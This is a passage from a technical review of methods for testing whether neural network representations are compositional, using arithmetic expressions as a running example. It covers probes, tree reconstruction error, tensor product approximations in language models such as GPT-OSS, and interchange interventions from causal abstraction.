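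As a control task for arithmetic, one could assign a random number from 2 to 18 to each of the 81 pairs of addends. A probe that learned these numbers as easily as the real sums would probably be memorising pairs. But high selectivity would not show that the network had added the digits. On the vector with three copied digits, a linear probe is highly selective, since it predicts every real sum and does poorly on the random numbers, but it does all the addition itself. A comparison with the inputs alone can detect when the probe is doing the arithmetic.

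*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises another objection. It tested a method that gets answers from a language model through a learned prompt. The method's accuracy on random labels was 74.48%, only about 20 points below its accuracy on parts of speech. This gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other evidence. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due only to the probe. If it were, the probe should be able to learn those labels from any representations. Selectivity is thus best used to compare similar probes on the same vectors, not as an absolute score.

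### Several values in one vector

A vector at "+" may also contain both the sum s and the quotient q because later layers need both, or because the network sends results back to earlier symbols. If the two lie in perpendicular directions, with strengths α and β, the squared distance between two vectors is

$$d^2=\alpha^2(\Delta s)^2+\beta^2(\Delta q)^2$$

The distances will usually correlate with both values, although a later layer can read either one without interference from the other. In Wen and colleagues' study of column addition, for example, the vectors encoded both the next digit and the carry.

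One can check for separable directions by training a probe for the sum on some combinations of sums and divisors and testing it on others. The training problems should include every sum and every divisor, and the two should be uncorrelated. If the directions are separable, the probe should output about 4 for 1+3 with any divisor, including in combinations left out of training.

The size of a correlation depends on the strengths α and β, so it is a poor guide to how important a value is. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each fact determined one output.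 But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy fact accounted for over 50% of the variation in the vectors in the last layer before the outputs, and the hard one for about 5%.

Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Networks can also represent a hard feature in more ways, so its variation spreads over more directions. Features that were common in the training data accounted for more variation than equally difficult rare ones.

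These biases can make distance comparisons misleading. Two networks trained on the same pair of hard features could seem less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Yet the hard feature was important despite its small share. Moving the vectors along its direction reversed the network's answer about the hard feature without changing its answer about the easy one, and this took a smaller movement than reversing the easy answer. The two directions were also separable, since moving along either one changed only the answer about that feature.

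If arithmetic networks have the same bias, copies of the digits could dominate the distances at "+", while the sum, which the network needs, contributes little. The distances could then correlate weakly with the sum and more strongly with a digit from elsewhere, even if the network's computation is correct and separable. But the bias does not always favour simple features. In transformers trained on brackets, maximum nesting depth accounted for the most variation in the encoder, and one type of image network favoured shape over colour even though colour was easier to learn. So one can't correct for the bias by assuming that simple features are always too prominent.

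### When the value depends on the divisor

In an entangled computation, the network's value for 1+3 changes with the divisor. Suppose a probe for the sum outputs 4.0 for (1+3)/2 but 4.6 for (1+3)/5, and similar shifts occur for other sums. If the probe was trained on balanced problems and the shifts also appear in combinations left out of its training, extra information in a separate direction can't easily explain them.

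The test must be applied along the direction that carries the sum, not to the whole vector. In the four balanced problems, a vector that holds the quotient will show an interaction between the addends and the divisor, because 2 − 1 − 4 + 2 = −1, even if it stores the quotient in a separate direction from the sum. Along the sum's direction, the same calculation gives 4 − 4 − 8 + 8 = 0, and only a departure from zero there suggests that the sum is entangled with the divisor.

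*Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization* (Zheng and Lapata, 2021) shows how such interference could make a network fail. The inputs described two relations that shared a middle item, roughly like "cat in house beside tree". Each relation had ten options. The training data contained every option, but its full sequences used only one option for the first relation, combined with all ten for the second. The test used the other 90 combinations.

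Zheng and Lapata's transformer was right every time when trained to identify only the second relation, but its accuracy on that relation fell to about 55% when it was trained to identify both. They explain that the vector for the shared item then had to encode both relations, and changes in the first interfered with how the network read the second. When they marked which relation the network should identify, so that it could build a different vector for each, accuracy on the second rose to 97%.

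Zheng and Lapata inferred the entanglement from accuracy and did not examine the vectors. But the test sequences were the same in all three conditions, so the new combinations alone cannot explain the failure. The result also suggests that entanglement is to be expected in arithmetic if a network always saw 1+3 with the same divisor during training, because nothing would have forced it to keep its value for 1+3 independent of the divisor.

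### When the leftover correlation is zero

A zero correlation does not show that the vector contains nothing else, or that the network computes each part separately. Interpreting a zero also requires knowing its floor.

Across the same four problems, (1+3)/2, (1+3)/4, (3+5)/2 and (3+5)/4, a vector at "+" that encodes only the sum gives a correlation of −0.5 between its distances and the differences in the divisor. The correlation is negative because two different problems with the same sum must have different divisors, so the smallest distances go with a large difference in divisors. If the vector also encodes the divisor in a perpendicular direction, and changes in the divisor move it less than changes in the sum, the correlation rises to exactly 0. A correlation of 0 therefore does not mean that the divisor is absent from the vector. This effect shrinks as the number of problems grows,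 but it is easy to miss in a small set.

Distances between vectors can also fail to reflect a value that the network encodes. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider four artificial neurons, each most active at a different preferred direction around a circle, and four inputs spaced 90 degrees apart. If the preferred directions line up with the inputs, each input activates one neuron, so all the vectors are equally far apart and the distances don't show which inputs are neighbours. Rotating the preferred directions by 45 degrees makes each input activate two neurons. Neighbouring inputs then have closer vectors than opposite ones, so the distances rank pairs of inputs in the same order as the angles between them. Both versions carry the same information, and a suitable linear readout can recover the input from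 either.

A probe can fail for similar reasons. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, a linear probe failed on vectors that a circular probe could decode.

Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. Each step produces the correct partial result in encrypted form, designed to be unreadable without the key. Such a system could follow the rule exactly while ordinary probes found neither matched nor leftover values. They note that encrypted computation is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason learned systems tend towards simpler formats.

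Even if the vector at "+" contains nothing about the divisor, the computation may not be separable through the sum. For example, a lookup table could keep a code for the pair 1 and 3 at "+" and bring in the divisor only at a later layer. It would show no leftover correlation beyond the floor.

### Leftover correlations and rule learning

Suppose a leftover correlation is well above its floor on balanced problems, remains when the addends are the same, is absent in an untrained network, and could not have come from the probe using copied digits. We can then conclude that training caused the network to bring information about the divisor or the quotient to "+", so the vector at that layer holds other information besides the sum.

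A correlation between the network's state at "+" and the quotient is compatible with the network having learned the rule. The rule specifies the values and the order of the operations, but not where the network must store the values. An encoder that reads in both directions could compute the sum, 4, at "+", divide it by 2 at "/", and then send the quotient back to "+". Measurements at successive layers can support this account if the sum appears at "+" before any information about the quotient does. A correlation from the last layer alone cannot distinguish this computation from one that mixed the addends with the divisor from the start.

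The leftover correlation is evidence against the rule if the network's value for 1+3 shifts with the divisor and the shift affects the answer. The errors should then depend on the combination. For example, the network might get (1+3)/5 wrong even though it handles 1+3 with other divisors and divides other sums by 5 correctly. Russin and colleagues suggest that imperfect compositionality explains their networks' failures on larger numbers and longer expressions. Their suggestion would need evidence of this kind, because a network can have the same leftover correlation and make none of these errors.

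## Fitting a compositional model and measuring what it misses

Correlations and probes test for one value at a time. Another approach is to fit the best compositional approximation to a network's vectors and measure its error. The network's vectors are compositional in the chosen sense if one vector per digit and a fixed way of combining them reproduce the vectors for all 729 expressions. If the fit is imperfect, the error divided by the total variation is the share of variation left unexplained.

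### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned this idea into a general procedure called tree reconstruction error (TRE). The experimenter first gives every input a tree that shows how its parts combine. In (1+3)/2, for example, 1 and 3 combine first, and the result combines with 2. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Choose a distance δ between vectors and an operation that combines two vectors into one.
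2. Assign an unknown vector to each elementary part, and approximate each input by combining the vectors of its parts as the tree specifies.
3. Adjust the unknown vectors until the total distance between the approximations and the network's own vectors is as small as possible.
4. Average the distances that remain.

Write f(x) for the network's vector for input x, and f̂(x) for the approximation built from the part vectors η. Then

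$$\eta^*=\arg\min_{\eta}\sum_i\delta\big(f(x_i),\hat f_{\eta}(x_i)\big),\qquad \text{TRE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\delta\big(f(x_i),\hat f_{\eta^*}(x_i)\big)$$

Suppose a network's vectors are (1, 0) for "hot", (0, 1) for "dog" and (4, 1) for "hot dog". Let the operation be addition and the distance be the squared straight-line distance. Adding the network's own word vectors gives (1, 1), which is a distance of 9 from the phrase's vector. But the procedure fits new word vectors, and the best fit is (2, 0) for "hot" and (1, 1) for "dog", which add up to (3, 1). Each of the three approximations is then off by 1, so the TRE is 1. The fit has moved part of the phrase's error onto the two words. If the data included many ordinary phrases containing "hot" or "dog", the fitted word vectors would stay near the network's own, and most of the error would fall on "hot dog".

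The result depends heavily on the operation. If it multiplies the first vector by 4 before adding, the network's own word vectors give exactly (4, 1), the TRE is 0, and the idiom looks perfectly compositional. This weight was chosen to fit one phrase, but Andreas shows that the problem is general. If every input has its own tree and the operation is unrestricted, some operation always brings the error to zero, much as in Zadrozny's triviality result. The experimenter therefore has to commit to a restricted class of operations.

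Addition is often too restrictive because it ignores order. In one experiment, networks exchanged messages about pairs of objects, and addition could not distinguish a green square and a blue triangle from a green triangle and a blue square. Andreas instead used Aθ + Bθ′, where θ and θ′ are the vectors for the first and second parts, and the matrices A and B transform them differently. The procedure fits both matrices along with the vectors.

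Many of the low-error languages in that experiment were trivial. Some networks sent the same message whatever the objects were, and a constant message is easy to reconstruct from parts. The TRE therefore needs a measure of accuracy alongside it, as do the shares defined earlier.

Tree reconstruction error (TRE) has an advantage over comparing distances. Andreas points out that inputs with very different trees can have the same representation, as when a system represents arithmetic expressions by their results. If a network gives 1+3 and 2+2 the same vector, its vectors will correlate imperfectly with the digits of the expressions, but the TRE can still be zero if the composition operation is addition of numbers.

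### Scores for words and phrases

Andreas also compared the error on individual compound nouns with human ratings of how compositional they are. The correlation was −0.34, so people tended to rate phrases with larger errors as less compositional. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the smallest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" some of the largest.

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, applied the method to four older language models, BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. They predicted the vector for each of 823,000 phrases from the model's vectors for the phrase's two halves. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry gave an extremely poor approximation. A weighted sum of the two plus a constant vector gave the best approximation in most cases. For one kind of BERT vector, the weights were 12 for the left half and 20 for the right.

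The raw scores were misleadingly high because vectors in these models point in similar directions, so even an unrelated phrase looks like a good match. Liu and Neubig therefore divided each prediction's cosine distance from the correct vector by its cosine distance from a random phrase's vector. For example, a prediction might have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the correct vector and 0.96 with the random one. The distances would be 0.02 and 0.04, giving a corrected error of 0.5.

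Liu and Neubig found little agreement with human judgements on 1,001 phrases, which matched idioms such as "devil's advocate" with ordinary phrases of similar structure and frequency. In older sets of rated phrases, including the one Andreas used, more frequent phrases tend to be rated as more compositional, so frequency may explain part of Andreas's correlation of −0.34. Liu and Neubig suggest that the models may not distinguish idioms from compositional phrases accurately, but a weighted sum may also be the wrong standard for these vectors.

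A good fit is more convincing if the model also predicts combinations left out of the fitting. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) test this for an additive model. They label each sentence with the concepts it contains, such as a location and a film genre, and first check whether the labels correlate with the sentence vectors. They then leave out one combination of concepts, fit one vector per concept to the remaining data, and predict the missing combination's vector as the sum of its concept vectors. They repeat the test with shuffled labels as a baseline.

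The correlations were well above this baseline, and the additive structure generally grew stronger during training. It also increased in deeper layers before declining in the top one. Beating shuffled labels shows that some additive structure is present, but with enough data, even a sum that accounted for only 5% of the variation could do that.

### Compositionality as compression

These methods all require the experimenter to choose the parts, whereas the definition in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* in principle uses whichever parts give the shortest description of the vectors.

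The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Let Z be a network's vectors for many inputs. The definition assumes that the shortest program for Z describes each vector by a "sentence" of discrete symbols, turns the sentences into vectors, and corrects the remaining errors. The length of this program has four components:

- K(p) is the length of the language, a probability distribution that shows which sentences are common.
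- K(W|p) is the length of the sentences W once the language is known.
- K(f) is the length of the function f that turns sentences into vectors.
- K(Z|W,f) is the length of the corrections.

Compositionality is the ratio of the total length to the length that remains once the sentences are known:

$$C(Z)=\frac{K(p)+K(W|p)+K(f)+K(Z|W,f)}{K(f)+K(Z|W,f)}$$

Suppose the language and sentences take 2,000 bits. If f is a lookup table that takes 18,000 bits and needs no corrections, C is 20,000/18,000, or about 1.1. If f is a rule that takes 500 bits and needs 500 bits of corrections, C is 3,000/1,000, or 3. The difference in size between a lookup table and a rule grows quickly with sentence length. With nine symbols and three positions, a lookup table needs 729 vectors, whereas a rule that concatenates one vector per symbol needs nine.

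This ratio avoids the problem of constant messages. If all the vectors are the same, the sentences have almost nothing to describe, so the ratio is low. But the ratio also falls when the vectors for individual symbols become longer, because f then takes more bits, even if the rule for combining them stays the same. Two networks of different widths could therefore follow the same rule and get different scores.

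Nobody can compute the ratio exactly. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every object, partly because no algorithm can always tell whether a candidate program will finish. Any practical compression method gives only an upper bound on K. The paper proposes training a network to translate vectors into discrete symbols and back, but leaves this to future work. It computes the full ratio only for artificial vectors generated by known programs.

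For real data, the paper fixes the sentences in advance and estimates the denominator by prequential coding. A model learns from the first few pairs of sentences and vectors, then predicts the next vector. Encoding that vector takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it, so it takes one bit if p is 1/2 and three bits if p is 1/8. The model then trains on that pair too and predicts the next vector. The total number of bits is small if the model learns the mapping from a few examples.

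The paper applied this method to messages that pairs of networks invented to describe objects. After ordinary training, the ratio was 1, the value for a completely arbitrary mapping. It was higher when the researchers periodically reset the networks and trained the new ones on the previous generation's messages. The ratios for five human languages were nearly equal, but the researchers assumed that all five are equally expressive, and they used machine translations of the English sentences for the other four.

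For a network trained on arithmetic, the expressions could serve as the sentences. The estimate would then depend on the model used for coding as well as on the network. If that model learned division slowly, the code would be long and the network would seem less compositional than it is.

### Fillers, roles and tensor products

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) use an operation that keeps track of position, and judge the approximation by whether the network can use it. They describe each input as a set of fillers (its symbols) and roles (the positions those symbols occupy). In 4/2, the filler 4 has the role of numerator and 2 has the role of denominator.

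Each filler and each role has its own vector. The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, is a table of every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. Let the fillers be 4 = (1, 3) and 2 = (2, 1), and the roles be numerator = (1, 0) and denominator = (0, 1). Then 4/2 becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

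For 2/4, the two columns swap. Adding the filler vectors alone would give (3, 4) in both cases. We can also recover the original fillers by multiplying the table by the role vectors. For example, the numerator's role vector gives (1, 3). This works because the two role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. For other role vectors, recovery is still exact if none of them is a weighted sum of the others, but we have to multiply by a vector calculated from all the role vectors.

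Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's four researchers, introduced tensor product representations in 1987 as a way for networks to hold symbolic structures. To compare them with a real network's vectors, McCoy and colleagues multiply the table by a matrix W and add a constant vector b:

$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

Here E is the approximation, and fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for the i-th filler and its role. W can stretch and rotate the table because a network could store the same structure in any stretched or rotated form.

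If the roles are fixed positions, this approximation is additively separable. It may fit poorly, because most functions of several symbols are not additively separable.

### Replacing the vectors in small networks

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. The first network they describe reverses lists of letters. Its encoder turns each list into one vector, and its decoder outputs the reversed list from that vector. They fit the tensor product formula to the encoder's vectors by minimising the squared error, then give the decoder each approximation in place of the original vector. Approximation accuracy is the fraction of test lists that the decoder still reverses without error.

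Tree reconstruction error counts every deviation between the vectors, whereas approximation accuracy does not fall when the approximation leaves out information that the decoder does not use.

The experimenter still has to choose the roles. McCoy and colleagues compared five schemes.

| Scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | second | 6 |
| Right to left | third from the end | 6 |
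| Both directions | second from the start and third from the end | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | 1 |

For reversal, positions in both directions gave an accuracy of at least 99.98% in all ten trained copies of the network. Positions counted from the right did nearly as well, but positions counted from the left did poorly, which makes sense because the network has to begin with the last letter.

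They repeated the test with four architectures and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. With positions counted in both directions, average accuracy was above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was a "bottleneck" transformer reversing lists, at 0.973. This is one of the harder cases because the decoder receives only the vector at the first position, which has to hold the whole list. In the standard transformer, each vector probably holds a single letter, so the near-perfect fit reveals little about how the model combines several letters.

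The bag-of-words scheme always fitted poorly on these tasks. It did much better on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, so its failure on the other tasks reflects how those networks represent lists. The method can also fall short on sorting, where no scheme scored above 0.871 for the standard transformer.

### Sentences in seven language models

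A language model does not normally condense a sentence into one vector. McCoy and colleagues supposed that the vector at the full stop might nearly do so, since it is the first that can depend on the whole sentence. They studied this vector at five layers in each of seven models, including Gemma-3-27b, Qwen3-14b and Llama-3.1-8b. For each layer, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from the vector.

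On simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoders were always right with both the original vectors and approximations based on the roles of subject, verb and object. For lists of three to five nouns, approximations based on each noun's position counted from both ends of the list worked about as well as the original vectors.

For sentences with varied grammar, roles based on word positions counted from both ends of the sentence worked better than roles based on grammar. This remained true when McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to output the grammatical structure instead of the words. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to record mainly word order.

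These results only show what information a new decoder can extract. To test what information the language model itself uses, McCoy and colleagues replaced vectors inside a working model.

### GPT-OSS on six tasks

The model was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three kinds of sentence rewriting, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. The arithmetic problems had the form a\*b+c or a+b\*c, with numbers from −9 to 9. GPT-OSS was right on 76% of the syllogisms and on about 94% or more of the problems in each of the other tasks.

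McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for all the varying parts of the input, in all 25 layers, and then had GPT-OSS generate its answer. They compared two hypotheses about what each vector encodes. In "7 + 2 * 3", the vector at 3 might encode only the 3 and its position, or it might also encode the numbers and operators before it, each with a role that depends on its own position and the position of the 3.

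The second hypothesis, which defines positions separately for each task, gave the best results on all six tasks. GPT-OSS's accuracy with the approximations stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task, and the gap was largest in arithmetic. Encoding each symbol alone did not keep accuracy this close to normal.

We should therefore expect leftover correlations between symbols in such a model, even when it solves the task. The vector at 3 holds information about the 7 because the model carries earlier symbols into later vectors, and a tensor product can hold several symbols while keeping them distinct.

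### Editing one pair at a time

If the whole vector is a sum of pairs, subtracting one pair and adding another should have the same effect as changing only that part of the input. McCoy and colleagues tested this in GPT-OSS. For −2+3\*(−4), they subtracted the fitted contribution of 3 from every vector that should contain it and added the contribution of 8 in the same role. The answer should then change from −14 to −34. Such edits worked 97.8% of the time.

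They could also move a symbol by changing its role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracting "polite" as a description of the object and adding it as a description of the subject should make the model respond as if the economists were polite. Moving an adjective this way worked in 98% of cases when the task was to rewrite sentences in the present tense. Across 31 types of edit on the six tasks, the success rate averaged 90.3%.

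An adjective's grammatical role usually changes with its position in the sentence, so an edit meant to change the role might change only the position. As a control, McCoy and colleagues paired edits that moved an adjective between the same two positions but between different grammatical roles. The edit with the matching roles worked at least 94% of the time. The other edit worked at most 7% of the time in sentences with prepositional phrases, but up to 61% of the time in those with relative clauses. The edits therefore depend on grammar, though in some sentences they also seem to work partly through word order.

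When McCoy and colleagues changed a symbol's identity only at its own position, leaving its traces in later vectors unchanged, the edit worked almost as well. Changing the symbol's role in the same way reduced success substantially. GPT-OSS's answer seems to depend little on traces of which number appeared earlier, and more on traces of how the symbols fit together. A leftover correlation that treated both kinds of trace alike would miss this difference.

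### New pairs of fillers and roles

A good approximation does not show that an encoder represents a symbol in related ways in different roles. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial encoder that gave each pair of filler and role its own random vector, so the vectors for "A in first place" and "A in second place" were unrelated. DISCOVER still fitted the encoder well because it could learn each pair separately.

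To rule this out, they withheld some pairs while fitting the approximation. For example, they might leave out every list with C in third place, then test whether the approximation still works for those lists. It can work only if the network's representation of C in third place follows from how it represents C in other places and other letters in third place. The artificial encoder failed this test, while an encoder built from real tensor products passed.

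The baseline assumes a decoder that correctly identifies which fillers are in the input but places the unfamiliar ones at random. With n unfamiliar pairs, it is right with probability 1/n!, so 1/2 for two pairs and 1/6 for three. The seven language models did substantially better than this baseline in all but some of the earliest layers, and GPT-OSS did so on five of its six tasks.

The exception was arithmetic. In the runs used to choose settings, accuracy with two unfamiliar pairs was 8% at first. It rose to 43%, still below the 50% baseline, when McCoy and colleagues added a penalty for using more dimensions than needed. They withheld three of the ten digits from each position during fitting, which may have left too few to learn from, or GPT-OSS may represent the same digit in less related ways at different positions. The evidence that the parts are reusable is therefore weakest for arithmetic,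 the task closest to (1+3)/2.

This test withholds pairs only from the approximation, not from the network's training. It therefore doesn't show whether such scores predict a network's own success on new inputs.

### What a richer set of roles can absorb

More detailed roles make a good fit easier to achieve. Suppose the role of the divisor in (a+b)/c includes both addends, so that the 2 in (1+3)/2 has the role "divisor of 1+3". There are then 81 roles and nine possible divisors, which make 729 role-divisor pairs, one for each expression. If the fit can give every pair its own vector, it will reproduce even the holistic network perfectly, as in the triviality result, because the roles now contain the context.

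McCoy and colleagues give evidence that the number of roles does not explain their results. In the small networks trained to copy, reverse or alternate letters, roles based on position in both directions always worked better than roles based on neighbours, even though there were only 21 of them, compared with 729. (For sorting, roles based on neighbours gave the best fit in two of the four architectures.) Counting positions from the left and counting them from the right often gave very different results, although each uses six roles.

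The evidence from GPT-OSS is less clear. The best scheme had more roles than its closest general-purpose competitor on five of the six tasks, including 185 versus 94 in arithmetic. The arithmetic roles also included the operators seen so far and whether a digit was negative. This is reasonable, since the rule treats a digit differently before "\*" than before "+", but it means that any interaction between a digit and an operator counts as structure rather than error.

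A scheme can also contain more information than the network does. If a network records only positions from the left, a scheme with positions in both directions can still fit perfectly, because the fitted model can ignore the extra information. To find out which roles a network needs, one would have to simplify the scheme until the accuracy fell. McCoy and colleagues did not do this, because they aimed to show that at least one such structure fits.

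The choice of fillers matters just as much in arithmetic. Here the fillers were the symbols of the problem, never partial results. With the operators and signs fixed, the approximation is a sum of one contribution from each digit, which cannot equal the product of two digits. Yet GPT-OSS solved nearly as many problems, so it must be able to do the multiplication later, at the positions where it writes the answer. This resembles the late computation that Mamidanna and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B, although the replacement test does not show that GPT-OSS normally multiplies that late.

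For (x₁+x₂)/x₃, a more direct test would use the sum as a filler. The expressions (1+3)/2 and (2+2)/2 would then have the same approximation, with 4 as the dividend and 2 as the divisor. If replacing the network's vectors with this approximation from some layer onward didn't change its answers, the later layers would need no information about the addends except their sum.

### Is the structure present but noisy?

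On the sentences with varied grammar, the decoder did better with the approximations than with the original vectors. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 71% of sentences from the originals but 96% from the approximations, although it had trained only on the originals.

McCoy and colleagues interpret this as a symbolic structure that the network realises imperfectly. The decoder learns to rely on the structure but makes mistakes where the vectors deviate from it, and the approximation removes those deviations. This fits what Smolensky calls limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but match them only approximately in practice.

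The result suggests that the decoder relies on something close to the fitted structure, since otherwise the approximations would probably disrupt its output. It does not show that the deviations from that structure are noise. The vector at the full stop is a fixed function of the text, so the deviations may be interactions, in which the effect of one word depends on the others.

Interactions alone can produce the same pattern, as in the earlier example of the coloured shapes. The responses had no noise and were 1 for the red circle, 3 for the red square, 4 for the blue circle and 10 for the blue square. The best additive approximation, which leaves out the interaction of 4, was 0, 4, 5 and 9. A linear decoder fitted by least squares to identify colour from the original responses puts the boundary between red and blue at 4.5, so it classifies the blue circle as red and gets the other three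 right. The same decoder gets all four right from the approximation.

The approximation also has an unfair advantage because DISCOVER builds it from the correct words and their positions. If the network's original vector no longer encodes which of two adjectives came first, the approximation restores that information. Some of the improvement from 71% to 96% may therefore come from information the original vector lacked.

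One could tell systematic deviations from noise-like ones by adding a term for each pair of words and checking whether the error shrinks on sentences left out of the fit. If it did, the deviations would follow a pattern that the simple sum doesn't capture. McCoy and colleagues allow for this possibility and suggest that deviations from exact symbolic structure might even help networks handle the less regular parts of language.

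They also cite the 90.3% success rate of their edits as evidence that GPT-OSS is only approximately symbolic. But even if the network's structure is exact, an edit can fail because DISCOVER estimated a pair's contribution poorly. The failures show a limit on how well the fitted structure describes GPT-OSS, but they do not measure how far GPT-OSS is from a symbol system.

### How the vectors arise

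The replacement test shows that vectors with a certain structure are enough to produce the network's behaviour, but not how the network makes its own vectors. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that networks calculate tensor products. Several other proposed ways of combining symbols in vectors are special cases of their formula, so we cannot tell from a good fit which of them a network uses.

Even a perfect fit can't rule out a lookup table. McCoy and colleagues give the example of word2vec, an older method that stores one vector per word. In a well-known though disputed result, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives approximately the vector for "queen". Word2vec doesn't build the vector for "queen" from parts, so any such structure must come from training. If "queen" were missing from the training data, its vector would not fit the pattern. Similarly, a network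 could store a separate vector for each of the 729 expressions, and training could arrange them so that a tensor product fits perfectly. The representations would then be compositional even though the network looked each one up instead of building it from parts.

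## Intervening on the parts

Even a perfect fit to a network's vectors does not show how the network uses them. To find out, an experimenter can change one thing inside the network, keep the rest of the problem the same and run the remaining layers. If the answer changes, those layers respond to the thing the experimenter changed. Correlation cannot show this, because the digits, the sum and the answer all vary together in ordinary problems.

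### Exchanging a partial result

Suppose we suspect that a certain vector holds the sum when a network solves (1+3)/2. We also run the network on (3+6)/3, copy the vector from the same place into the run on (1+3)/2, and let the later layers finish. Three answers would be informative:

- 4.5, which is 9 divided by 2, means that the later layers take the sum from this vector and the divisor from elsewhere.
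- 2, the original answer, means that they do not use the vector for the sum.
- 3, the answer to the other problem, means that the vector already carries the quotient or everything needed to compute it.

The two problems need different sums and different divisors. If their sums are the same, the rule predicts no change, so even exchanging vectors that the network doesn't use passes the test. This happens in about 7.5% of random pairs of the 729 expressions. The divisors are the same in one pair in nine, and an exchange that carries over the whole answer then passes.

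An answer of 4.5 could also come from a lookup table. The copied vector may hold a code for the pair 3 and 6 that later layers combine with the divisor 2 to find the stored answer to (3+6)/2. A stricter test replaces only the component of the vector that carries the sum, leaving any traces of the 1 and 3 in place. The answer is still 4.5 if the later layers use only the sum. If they look up pairs, they receive a mixture of two codes, and there is no reason to expect 4.5.

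### Interchange accuracy

The theory of causal abstraction uses this test to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It treats an algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. Here the variables are the three digits, the sum s = x₁+x₂ and the answer s/x₃. A network implements the algorithm if one can match components of its vectors with these variables so that changing a component has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable.

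Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed a graded score for this, interchange intervention accuracy, or interchange accuracy for short:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{\text{exchanges after which the network gives the algorithm's answer}}{\text{all exchanges tested}}$$

A score of 1 means the network always responds as the algorithm would. Interpreting a score of 0.8 requires comparing it with the network's accuracy without any exchange and with the score of an exchange that has no effect.

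The sum need not have neurons of its own, since training tends to spread information over many of them. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, therefore looks for the right directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe how it works. A matrix R rotates each vector, the experimenter exchanges the first k entries of the rotated vectors, and the inverse matrix rotates the result back:

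$$h'=R^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}\text{first }k\text{ entries of }Rh_{\text{source}}\\ \text{remaining entries of }Rh_{\text{base}}\end{pmatrix}$$

The base is the problem the network is solving, and the source is the problem that supplies the new value. The search adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to make the network's answers after an exchange match the algorithm's as often as possible. The score then comes from exchanges that the search did not use.

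Geiger and colleagues applied this to a small network whose task was to determine whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs contained matching objects or neither did. The proposed algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. No sets of individual neurons corresponded to these results, but according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a rotation was enough to find them.

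### The flexible-mapping objection

The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function between the network's vectors and the algorithm's variables, not just a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that this allows too much. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some such function gives a perfect score. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that each layer gives different inputs different vectors, and that for every possible output, each layer has some vector that leads to it. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

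If the vector still identifies the whole input, a flexible enough mapping can compute the sum itself. Some vector makes the later layers output 4.5, so the mapping can also supply that vector when the exchange requires it. The mapping then does the arithmetic, much as a probe can add digits that a network has only copied. A lookup table with 729 entries could therefore get a perfect score for computing the sum.

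Sutter and colleagues found such mappings in practice by replacing rotations with small reversible neural networks. On the task with two pairs of objects, they reached an interchange accuracy above 80% on networks with random weights. They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm's one variable records the order of the names. A flexible mapping matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping scored nearly 100% at every stage of training.

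These mappings had low interchange accuracy when the test sentences used names that had not appeared during fitting. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that training will find it from limited data or that the mapping it finds will generalise.

Rotations gave more sensible results. Their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. But the scores sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can contribute part of the solution.

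### Which mappings to allow

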